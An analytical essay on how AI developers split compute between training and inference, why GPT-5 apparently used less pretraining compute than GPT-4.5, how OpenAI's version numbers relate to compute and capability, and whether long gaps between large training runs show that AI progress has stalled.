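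Anthropic's spending moved in the opposite direction. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, or 40 percent of the total. That $6.8 billion total may be somewhat low, because Anthropic reported $7.3 billion in compute spending for the year in the prospectus for its stock market listing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

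The prospectus also covers the first half of 2026, when Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27 percent of this went to serving paying customers, down from 44 percent a year earlier, although revenue had grown fourteenfold. At most another 7 percent went to serving free users. At least 66 percent went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The company doesn't break down this 66 percent, which includes its staff's everyday use of Claude.

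Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. It could have met more of that demand by cutting R&D, but it chose to keep most of its compute for work other than serving customers. It is unclear how long Anthropic can do this, since customers who can't get enough capacity may go to a competitor.

Developers have to make this choice because they can't add large amounts of compute quickly. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* notes that Anthropic must book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use. If demand rises faster than planned, the company can take chips from research, limit its customers or rent more compute at short notice. Renting at short notice costs more per unit of compute, and Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic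 any time soon* reports that Anthropic expects it may have to do so more often. Its monthly payments to SpaceX are due to reach about $3.1 billion, roughly two and a half times the amount in the May agreement.

Revenue from inference also pays for larger clusters. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. A company that uses more of its chips to serve customers this year may have to postpone a large training run, but it can afford more chips for a later one.

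## Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI faced this trade-off between serving customers and doing larger training runs when it built GPT-5, which very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. The company may have been unable to train a larger model, or it may have been able to but found a way to get a better model with less compute. Which explanation is right depends on how much larger the model would have been.

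### The Orion project

OpenAI began work on GPT-4.5, called Orion internally, around spring 2023. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes on OpenAI's video about the model, quotes a team member saying that staff already knew a big new cluster was coming. They prepared for about a year before the training run started, and the project took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

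Training GPT-4.5 was difficult. OpenAI had no single cluster with enough compute, so it split the run across several, according to Tootoonchian, whom Lockwood quotes. New generations of hardware also fail often early in a run. At one point the run was expected to take about two more years, but engineers shortened it by fixing problems while the model trained. Fixing one bug, in a simple summation function in the PyTorch software library, resolved several faults that had seemed unrelated.

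In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's Orion project was late and very expensive. According to extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, Microsoft had expected the model around mid-2024. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, each costing around half a billion dollars, and both fell short of researchers' hopes. That cost is above Epoch AI's middle estimate of $390 million for GPT-4.5's final run, but well within the estimate's range. If OpenAI did one of these runs in 2024 and never released the result, its largest runs took about a fifth of that year's R&D compute spending instead of a tenth.

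The researchers also wanted more good data than the public internet offered, so OpenAI hired people to write code and solve mathematics problems to train Orion. A thousand people each writing 5,000 words a day would need about five months to produce a billion tokens, assuming three quarters of a word per token. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens. Writing on that scale can help with post-training, where small amounts of data matter, but it adds almost nothing to a pretraining run.

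A month before the Journal's article, The Information had reported that Orion improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Orion was not consistently better at programming either, according to a summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*. Two former employees told Kahn (2025), the reporter of *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, that OpenAI had intended Orion to be GPT-5, but that it never showed a large enough improvement across the board. The final name is weak evidence of a change in plan, because a model with ten times GPT-4's compute would have been called 4.5 anyway under the convention that each whole version number represents a hundredfold increase in compute.

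### GPT-4.5's short life, and its successor

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which Kahn puts at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Subscribers to the $200-a-month plan got the model first, and Altman said other subscribers would have to wait a week because OpenAI didn't have enough computing capacity. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) described it as the company's largest model and "not a replacement for GPT‑4o". OpenAI was already unsure whether to keep offering it through the API, the service that lets developers build products on its models.

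Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, called the model "a nothing burger", but the team that built it said in the video that people liked it much more than the team had expected. VentureBeat quotes developers who used it every day and were upset to lose it.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July. It explained in *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* that the new GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many key tasks at much lower cost. GPT-4.1 solved 54.6 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, while GPT-4.5 solved 38 percent. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, 38 and 19 times less than GPT-4.5. The older model still did better on some tests of science and of following instructions. GPT-4.1 was not a reasoning model, so reasoning methods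 can't be the only reason smaller models caught up. According to a user's summary in the forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, explained that the company needed its GPUs back.

GPT-5 followed on 7 August. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had built it on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. Some informed observers had expected OpenAI to use GPT-4.5. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, AI Futures Project thought GPT-5 would be GPT-4.5, or a new model of similar size, with added post-training.

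OpenAI hasn't published a compute figure for either model, so Epoch AI's conclusion that GPT-5 used less remains an informed estimate. GPT-5's speed supports it only weakly, because even a small model can take a lot of compute to train. A model with a quarter of GPT-4.5's active parameters would need just as much pretraining compute if it trained on four times as many tokens.

### Epoch AI's explanation

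Around September 2024, researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem in steps before they answer. At the time, pretraining still took about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Epoch AI argues that with these methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling pretraining would add $400 million, and tripling post-training would add $4 million. If both would improve the model equally, it makes no sense to pay for more pretraining until post-training has become much more expensive.

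Epoch AI also estimates that reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. It gives this example:

| Method | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older post-training | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The total falls by a factor of about nine. Post-training costs $2 million in both rows, so the saving comes entirely from better methods. A developer can spend part of that saving on more post-training and get a better model that still costs less than the original. Epoch AI thinks this is roughly what OpenAI did with GPT-5.

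The dollar figures in the table are illustrative, and GPT-4.5 probably cost roughly twice as much as shown. Doubling every figure would leave the ratio unchanged, so the tenfold factor matters more. Epoch AI estimated it from limited data and warns that it varies between benchmarks. The total falls only to $69 million if the true factor is 3, and to about $9 million if it is 30. These figures all exclude the cost of experiments, which rose as developers worked out how to use the new methods.

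In OpenAI's own scores, how well GPT-4.5 does against other models depends heavily on the benchmark. The table compares it with GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had already released.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
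| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built its early reasoning models on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If o3-mini came from GPT-4o mini, Epoch AI's ranges imply that training o3-mini took no more than about 1.3e25 FLOP, less than a fifteenth of the 2.3e26 that the cluster evidence suggests for GPT-4.5. Reasoning more than made up for that difference on the mathematics test, but on the freelance jobs o3-mini did much worse than GPT-4.5 and worse than even GPT-4o.

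Reasoning methods are therefore only a partial substitute for pretraining. OpenAI's staff said in the video that pretraining raises a model's intelligence broadly, while the gains from reasoning are more specific to certain fields. Reasoning helps most in coding and mathematics, where OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, so the company could more easily accept a smaller pretrained model.

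### Why OpenAI didn't build GPT-5 on GPT-4.5

OpenAI had already paid for GPT-4.5's pretraining, so it could have used the new post-training methods on that model without pretraining another. Epoch AI argues that it didn't mainly because of the cost of experiments. Post-training involves a lot of trial and error, and each trial requires the model to attempt many problems. If OpenAI's costs were proportional to its prices, a budget for 300 such experiments on GPT-4o would have paid for only 10 to 20 on GPT-4.5.

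Good training tasks were also scarce, because people have to design them and make sure that a computer can check the answers. This scarcity helps explain why OpenAI couldn't keep post-training the small model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's, but not why OpenAI preferred a small model, since a large one could have learned from the same tasks.

Competitors put pressure on OpenAI to avoid delays. Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. He said this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

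GPT-4.5's main training run probably ended in September 2024, eleven months before GPT-5 came out. That seems long enough to add reasoning to GPT-4.5, so a lack of time is a convincing explanation only if the hardware made the work very slow. It probably did, because OpenAI's older servers had too little memory to run such a large model efficiently, and the first building at Abilene opened only after GPT-5's release.

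Serving costs may have mattered more than Epoch AI suggests. It lists them as a possible reason but says their role is unclear, because OpenAI could have distilled the large model by training a smaller one to imitate it. ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 came out, according to Fortune (2025). If OpenAI had moved a tenth of its serving from GPT-4o to a model 15 times as expensive to run, it would have needed 2.4 times as many chips for serving overall. Inference already used about half of OpenAI's compute, so the company would not have had enough chips. Distillation avoids that problem, but OpenAI would still have had to post-train the large model first.

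### When post-training stops being cheap

Developers can increase post-training very quickly only while it is a small part of the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training can grow tenfold every four months. The table applies that rate to the cheaper model in Epoch AI's example and keeps pretraining fixed at $20 million.

| Months later | Post-training | Total | Extra cost of tripling post-training |
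|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million | $22 million | $4 million |
| 4 | $20 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| 8 | $200 million | $220 million | $400 million |
| 12 | $2 billion | $2.02 billion | $4 billion |

After four months, tripling either stage costs $40 million, so post-training is no longer cheaper to scale up. After eight months, the model costs more than the $202 million model it was meant to be cheaper than. Four months after the end of the table, post-training would cost $20 billion, more than twice what OpenAI spent on all its R&D compute in 2025.

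A simple model of the trade-off gives the same result. Let P be the compute for pretraining and R the compute for post-training, and suppose that performance depends on their product, P × R, so that tripling either has the same effect. For any given product, the total P + R is smallest when P = R. A developer that starts with 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training should therefore expand post-training alone until the two are equal, then expand both together. Nobody outside the companies knows the best ratio in practice, and it probably differs between tasks. But as long as both stages remain useful, pretraining compute has to start growing again at some point.

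Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, expected reasoning to define 2025 while pretraining met diminishing returns, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He later wrote that pretraining wasn't dead but was waiting for reasoning "to catch up to log-linear returns". He meant that the easy gains from reasoning would run out, and each further improvement would then take a constant multiple of the compute, as it already did in pretraining.

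Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that post-training could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. Epoch therefore expected OpenAI's next main model to use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI returned to larger runs in 2026. SemiAnalysis described GPT-5.5, released in April, as the company's first larger pretraining run since GPT-4.5. Mark Chen then explained why pretraining is not dead in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), an interview with the podcast Latent Space. GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Even the lowest estimate puts its compute at 19 times GPT-4's, compared with ten times for GPT-4.5. The timing fits Epoch AI's argument, but OpenAI also received its first large clusters of Blackwell chips during this period, so it might have trained larger models even if post-training had still required little compute.

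### A disappointing run or a shortage of chips

Critics argue that GPT-5 used less compute because GPT-4.5 had disappointed. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Marcus presented GPT-4.5, code-named Orion, as the failure of pure scaling in early 2025. The Decoder repeats a claim from The Information that changes to pretraining worked on small models but not on larger ones. On this view, OpenAI had the chips for another large run but used them for reasoning instead.

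Statements by OpenAI's staff support part of this. Deciphr AI quotes one of them as saying "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce." Lockwood's transcript of the passage has only the narrower claim that the team had become "much more data bound" for some aspects of the data. Both statements seem to conflict with Altman's remark, less than two months earlier, that OpenAI lacked the capacity to offer GPT-4.5 to all its subscribers. They are compatible if OpenAI had enough chips to train such a model but not enough to serve it to everyone who wanted it.

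To release GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI would have had to finish most of the training by about the end of May. Its R&D compute from January to May comes to roughly 1.2e27 FLOP at 16-bit precision, under the same assumptions that give an estimate of 4.9e27 FLOP for all of 2025.

| Possible GPT-5 | New pretraining needed | Share of R&D compute, January to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times GPT-4's compute | 2.1e27 FLOP | about 170% |
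| New model of GPT-4.5's size | 2.3e26 FLOP | about 19% |
| GPT-4.5 with reasoning added | None | Post-training only |

OpenAI could not have trained a model with a hundredfold increase in compute in time. Training it would have taken 170 percent of the company's R&D compute, or 87 percent with 8-bit numbers, which is still unrealistic, and few of those chips were in the same place. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that people who thought pretraining was over should "let the labs cook", because the sites for a hundredfold increase take time to build.

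OpenAI could have trained a second model of GPT-4.5's size, though it would have taken about twice the share of R&D compute that all of the company's final runs took in 2024. A shortage of training chips therefore can't explain why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had other uses for the chips, and its managers were used to turning projects down. In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with the Core Memory podcast, Chen discusses ranking about 300 internal research projects that compete for compute.

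GPT-4.5's weak results were probably part of the reason for that choice. The reports of disappointment rely on anonymous sources, but they fit well with OpenAI's decision to withdraw the model from its API less than five months after release. A model that clearly beat Anthropic's at coding would have justified using many more chips. Pretraining still produced gains, since GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o on every test in the table above, but OpenAI may have found the improvement too small for its cost when reasoning offered a larger one for less money.

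The larger runs of 2026 are also evidence that OpenAI had not given up on scale. GPT-5.5 is better evidence than Astra because SemiAnalysis's claim about GPT-5.5 is specifically about pretraining, while nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of Astra's compute went into pretraining. If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI went back to larger pretraining runs within about a year of withdrawing GPT-4.5.

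## Version names and intermediate releases

GPT-5.5 may have marked OpenAI's return to larger pretraining runs, but its version number is only 0.1 higher than GPT-5.4's. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had moved to a new whole number for GPT-5, which probably used a smaller training run than GPT-4.5. These numbers could reflect the size of the pretrained model, the quality of the product, or just what OpenAI thought would sell, and anyone who uses them to judge the pace of AI needs to know which.

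### Names and compute

The last column of the table shows the number each model would have if OpenAI had applied the hundredfold convention exactly, starting from GPT-4. A model with m times GPT-4's compute gets the number 4 + log₁₀(m) / 2, so a tenfold increase adds 0.5 and a hundredfold increase adds 1.

| Name | Released | Compute, as a multiple of GPT-4's | Number by the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
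| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.015 | 3.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | Not disclosed | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Late 2023 | Not disclosed | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 1.8 | 4.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 2, if OpenAI built it on GPT-4o | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 11 to 18 | 4.5 to 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | November 2025 to April 2026 | Not disclosed | |
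| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 19 to 148 | 4.6 to 5.1 |

The figure for GPT-5 and the higher one for GPT-4.5 come from a table that Epoch AI published in July 2026. It lists GPT-4.5 at 3.8e26 FLOP, six times the figure in Epoch AI's older list and slightly more than the 3.5e26 it now gives for Grok-3. GPT-4.5 may therefore have been the largest run of its time, but the difference is far too small to be sure. Epoch AI calls the GPT-5 figure "speculative", which, according to its *Data on AI Models*, means the figure could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction.

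Up to GPT-4.5, the version numbers fit the training compute well. OpenAI kept the 4 for GPT-4o, which used about as much compute as GPT-4, and gave o1 a name outside the series even though it was a much better model. GPT-3.5 can't be checked, but under the convention it should have used about 3e24 FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3.

The pattern breaks down with GPT-5, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't restore it. Under the pattern, GPT-6 should have used 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. The highest estimate for Astra is about 100 times, which is just enough for GPT-5.

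### Names and performance

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If version numbers tracked quality, models with larger name changes should show larger gains on the index.

| Older model | Newer model | Change of name | Gain in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | o1 | New series | 13.5 |
| o3 | GPT-5 | Whole number | 2.9 |
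| GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | One tenth | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | One tenth | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Whole number | about 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | None | 4.3 |

The last row shows a clearly better model that Anthropic released under the same name as its predecessor. Users nicknamed the newer one Claude 3.6 Sonnet. By this measure, the step to GPT-6 was about as large as the step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. Each score is uncertain by several points, so small differences between the rows mean little, but o1's gain is much larger than the rest. The order of version numbers is a better guide to capability than the size of the gaps between them, with some exceptions. For example, GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4.5 with a lower number and practically the same score.

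A single index can hide large differences between models on particular tests. In OpenAI's own comparison, Astra scored 64.6 percent on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, against 22.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Artificial Analysis's combined index, the two models were only 0.3 points apart, and Claude Fable 5.1 was more than four points ahead of both. OpenAI could therefore cite a benchmark to support calling Astra either a new generation or a modest update.

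Users also care about things that these tests don't measure. According to *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, GPT-4 could take in 33,000 tokens at a time and GPT-5 could take in 400,000, while the price of a million tokens fell from $37.50 to $3.44. GPT-5 was also several models under one name, with a router that selected which one answered. GPT-5 can therefore fairly be called a better product, but so could GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which didn't get new version numbers.

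The remaining explanation is marketing, which is hard to disprove because it is consistent with any name. OpenAI seems to have changed its practice in 2025. Until then, outsiders could roughly estimate a model's training compute from a whole version number, but since then whole numbers have mainly marked the models OpenAI wants to present as a new generation. OpenAI used the phrase "new generation" for Astra and published no compute figure for it.

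### Anthropic's size tiers

Anthropic's model names include a series number and a size tier. Within each series, Haiku is the smallest model, Sonnet the middle one and Opus the largest. The tiers only rank models within a series. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet used about twice as much training compute as Claude 3 Opus, the largest model of the previous series. Lower tiers also catch up quickly in performance. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has almost the same ECI score as Claude Opus 4, released five months earlier.

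Under this scheme, a new Sonnet can be much better than the last one without its name implying a much larger training run. But Anthropic hasn't kept strictly to the three tiers. Someone who knows only Haiku, Sonnet and Opus couldn't tell the size of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, from its name.

### Small steps and large expectations

Frequent releases make improvement less noticeable, because people compare each new model with one that is a few weeks old. A whole-number version name raises their expectations. People who remember the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 expect another of that size, and those who know the naming convention expect a hundred times the compute.

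Epoch AI has counted how often the top model on its index changed. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days.

GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June 2026, scored about 35 points more than GPT-4. The lead changed 17 times over that span, so the average gain was 2.1 points, which is less than the uncertainty in most of the scores. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. OpenAI's GPT-5 led for 61 days, until the company's GPT-5 Pro scored half a point more. If only clear improvements counted, there would be fewer leaders, and some would have led for longer.

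The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* concludes that jumps between leaders have become faster but smaller. That is true, and it explains why a new leader rarely looks impressive next to the old one. But the count of jumps doesn't show whether overall progress sped up or slowed down, because seventeen small steps can add up to more or less than two large ones.

### How people received GPT-5

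OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and much of the press took it as a sign that AI was slowing down. New Scientist wrote in a headline that the model's "modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". The New Yorker asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better, and the Financial Times asked whether it was hitting a wall. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told the Financial Times that people had expected something totally new and hadn't got it. Marcus, the critic who had dismissed GPT-4.5, treated GPT-5 as the central test of scaling and said it had failed.

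GPT-5 compared unimpressively with its rivals. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* gives the model an ECI score of 150, against 147 for xAI's Grok 4 and 145 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both only one or two months older. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, GPT-5 scored 10 percent and Grok 4 scored 16 percent. Wildeford's *GPT-5* found the model about level with Google's and xAI's models in science and only marginally ahead on a test of research tasks. Still, its three-point ECI lead over Grok 4 was larger than the average gain by a new leader, and it stayed at the top for longer than most.

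Some people in Washington drew policy conclusions from GPT-5. Two days after its release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of mass job losses were overhyped. Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety policy, reported that people who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. Obsolete links this reaction to Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China.

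Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that OpenAI had botched the launch of a good set of models. He accepted that the step from o3 to GPT-5 was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he argued that o1 and o3 had already delivered most of the progress since GPT-4, and that critics were leaving this out. Many users had also judged GPT-5 by the quick answers that the router gave them by default, although the slower "thinking" version was much stronger. And people assumed that OpenAI had used far more compute on the model than it had, so they saw an efficient model as a failed attempt at a huge one.

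Mowshowitz compared the episode to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and a similar mix of timing and first impressions led people to overrate it. He worried that officials would now make the opposite mistake. But he didn't think GPT-5 explained the government's policy on chips, because the administration had been trying to increase American chip sales for months before the release. That seems right, since Nvidia had announced in mid-July, more than three weeks before GPT-5 came out, that the government would allow the H20 sales.

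The index supports his point about o1 and o3. GPT-5 scored 24.2 points higher than GPT-4, but o3 had already gained 21.3 of those points, or 88 percent. The critics were therefore right that GPT-5 itself added little, but wrong to treat that small step as a measure of all the progress since GPT-4.

### Comparing the generations

A fair comparison is between the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. New Scientist's reporter said the second gain was smaller on many benchmarks, and gave Obsolete two examples. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 percent and GPT-4 scored 86 percent, while GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 scored 0 percent, GPT-4 scored 67 percent and GPT-5 scored 93.4 percent.

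Neither test left room for a second jump of the same size. A model that scores 86 percent can gain at most 14 points. But the share of wrong answers on HumanEval fell by a factor of three with GPT-4, from 100 to 33 percent, and then by a factor of five with GPT-5, to 6.6 percent.

The alternative is a measure without a maximum score. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes on 50% of attempts, measured by how long they take people. Obsolete gives time horizons of 9 seconds for GPT-3, 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch AI calculates a 36-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and a 25-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

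The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 also took less time, 29 months compared with 34 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The horizon grew 36-fold in the earlier period, doubling every 6.6 months, and 25-fold in the later one, doubling every 6.2 months. On this measure the pace was practically the same in both periods.

Epoch AI also compared scores on other benchmarks and found large improvements in both generations. This evidence is weakened by the fact that Epoch AI deliberately chose tests that were prominent at the time and that the older model did badly on. Any reasonably good successor would show a large gain on such tests. The comparison also understates GPT-5's gain on some tests, because Epoch AI had no scores for the original GPT-4 on them and used scores from later, improved versions of GPT-4 instead.

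The time horizon also has limits. It mostly covers programming and similar tasks, in which reasoning models are especially strong, and the estimates change when METR updates its tests. Epoch AI's page for GPT-5 now shows 3 hours 23 minutes, about 50% longer than the original figure.

None of these measures can show what larger training runs contributed. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3, and GPT-5 used perhaps three times as much as GPT-4. Similar gains from such different increases suggest that most of GPT-5's improvement came from better methods, but they are little help in estimating what a hundredfold increase in compute would have added.

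### The same models under other numbers

Obsolete suggests that OpenAI could have used the name GPT-5 for o3, its second reasoning model, which it announced in December 2024. That GPT-5 would have scored about 18 points more than GPT-4o on the ECI, and the model released in August 2025 would have been GPT-5.1, with an ordinary gain of three points. The models and their dates would have been the same, but three major publications would have been unlikely to ask whether GPT-5.1 meant the end of progress.

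Other naming choices would have gone worse. If OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 as GPT-5, as it reportedly first intended, GPT-5 would have been very expensive and scored five points lower than o1, released two months earlier. If OpenAI had followed the convention strictly, the August model would have been GPT-4.2. Nobody would have expected a great leap from that name, but critics could have asked why there was still no GPT-5 after 29 months. Some people were already saying in 2024, before GPT-5 was released, that progress had stalled.

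Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes the disappointment with GPT-5 to more frequent releases. That explains why GPT-5 looked like a small step, but GPT-5.2 was a similar step, and its name gave no reason to expect a new generation. GPT-5's version number probably contributed to the disappointment at least as much as the release schedule did. Altman had also raised expectations by saying that the model scared him.

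A different name would not have fixed GPT-5's launch, in which OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, the router malfunctioned, and users often couldn't tell which model had answered them. It also would not have changed GPT-5's narrow lead over its rivals. Even if OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, people would have compared GPT-5 with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, unless xAI and Google would have been slower to build reasoning models without o1 as evidence that the method worked.

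## Whether a long interval shows that progress has stalled

Claims that AI had stalled were almost a year old when GPT-5 came out. According to Transformer, news outlets ran headlines in autumn 2024 saying that scaling was dead, because companies reportedly no longer saw enough return from larger pretraining runs to keep up their pace. GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this in February 2025, as did GPT-5, the first numbered GPT model to use less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Hoffmann interviewed Gary Marcus in *‘Not on the Best Path’* about his view that large language models have reached a "point of diminishing returns".

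People who argue this way seldom spell out every step. The argument seems to be:

1. Larger training runs produced most of the past gains in AI.
2. For two years after GPT-4, no developer released a model trained with much more compute.
3. Developers would have trained one if it had been worth the cost.
4. Larger runs have therefore stopped paying off.

A long interval would show that AI has stopped improving, as some people conclude, only if larger training runs were the only source of progress.

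### Whether larger runs drove past gains

Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3 can't show how much of the gain came from compute, because OpenAI also had almost three years to improve its data and methods. A better comparison is between models of different sizes that one developer released together. Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes on 23 July 2024, and Epoch AI has scored all of them on its capabilities index, the ECI.

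| Version | Compute, relative to the smallest | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1 | 115.4 | 104.2 to 121.4 |
| 70 billion | 9 | 125.5 | 120.1 to 127.3 |
| 405 billion | 51 | 129.0 | 124.7 to 130.8 |

The compute column assumes that all three versions trained on the same amount of text, which is roughly what Meta did. From the smallest to the largest, the score rose 13.6 points for 51 times the compute, or 8 points per tenfold increase. The gain per tenfold increase was 10.8 points between the first two versions and 4.6 between the last two. That could be an early sign of diminishing returns, but the ranges are too wide to tell. Larger runs clearly made models better, but this comparison doesn't show that they produced most of the past gains.

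### Whether developers would have trained a larger model

In late 2024, nobody had released a model much larger than GPT-4, since the record was only 2.4 times GPT-4's compute. That changed in February 2025 with Grok-3 and GPT-4.5. When GPT-5 came out in August, critics could still say that nobody had released a model trained with 100 times GPT-4's compute, but two developers had already tried a run with at least ten times as much.

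The third premise assumes that developers were able to train a larger model. For much of the period they weren't, because they had too few chips and no single site large enough.

By the time developers had the hardware for a larger training run, post-training had become a cheaper way to improve a model, even if the larger run would have worked exactly as the scaling laws predict. The lack of a larger model is therefore evidence that another method gave more improvement for the money, but it doesn't show that larger runs had stopped working.

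That comparison can change again. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, Trevor Chow (writing as tmychow) argues that reasoning models become very expensive to serve under heavy use because they write so much text before answering. At some point, a larger model that needs fewer tokens to reach the same answer is cheaper to run. He also expects reinforcement learning to become costly as developers extend it to more kinds of work, partly because training in one area can make a model worse in another.

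### A toy case

Suppose a model's ability rises by 8 points for every tenfold increase in compute, as it did across the Llama 3.1 versions. Suppose also that a developer's available compute grows fivefold a year, but the developer releases only two models, one trained with the original amount of compute and one with 100 times as much. The two releases are then 34 months apart.

Suppose algorithms also improve threefold a year, and the developer updates its model with these improvements without using more compute. The table shows the points gained since the first release. The last column is for a developer that also uses all the available compute for every update.

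| Months after first release | Two releases only | Algorithm updates as well | All available compute every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| 17 (halfway) | 0 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| 34, before the large run comes out | 0 | 10.9 | 26.9 |
| 34, after it comes out | 16 | 26.9 | 26.9 |

With only two releases, an observer at month 17 sees no progress, even though the relation between compute and ability has not changed. Algorithm updates make some progress visible between the releases. They add 3.8 points a year, about 41 percent of the pace in the last column, and by month 34 they have added about two thirds as many points as the hundredfold run will. Algorithm updates alone would take 4.2 years to match a hundredfold increase in compute.

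An observer at month 17 would see the same 5.5 points whether or not larger runs still worked, and nothing released during the interval would show which was true. The observer could therefore wrongly conclude that progress had stalled. At month 34, when 16 points arrive in a day, the observer could make the opposite mistake and take a single large run for a lasting acceleration.

### The ECI from 2023 to 2026

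The real index also had a slow stretch. The scores below are from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, except for GPT-6 Astra's, which Epoch AI published two weeks later.

| Model | Released | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 17 |
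| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | about 12 |

The people who saw little progress in early 2024 were right. The leading score rose by less than 3 points in fourteen months. Even in the toy case with algorithm updates, it would have risen by about 6.5 points, given that GPT-4o used an estimated 1.8 times as much compute as GPT-4.

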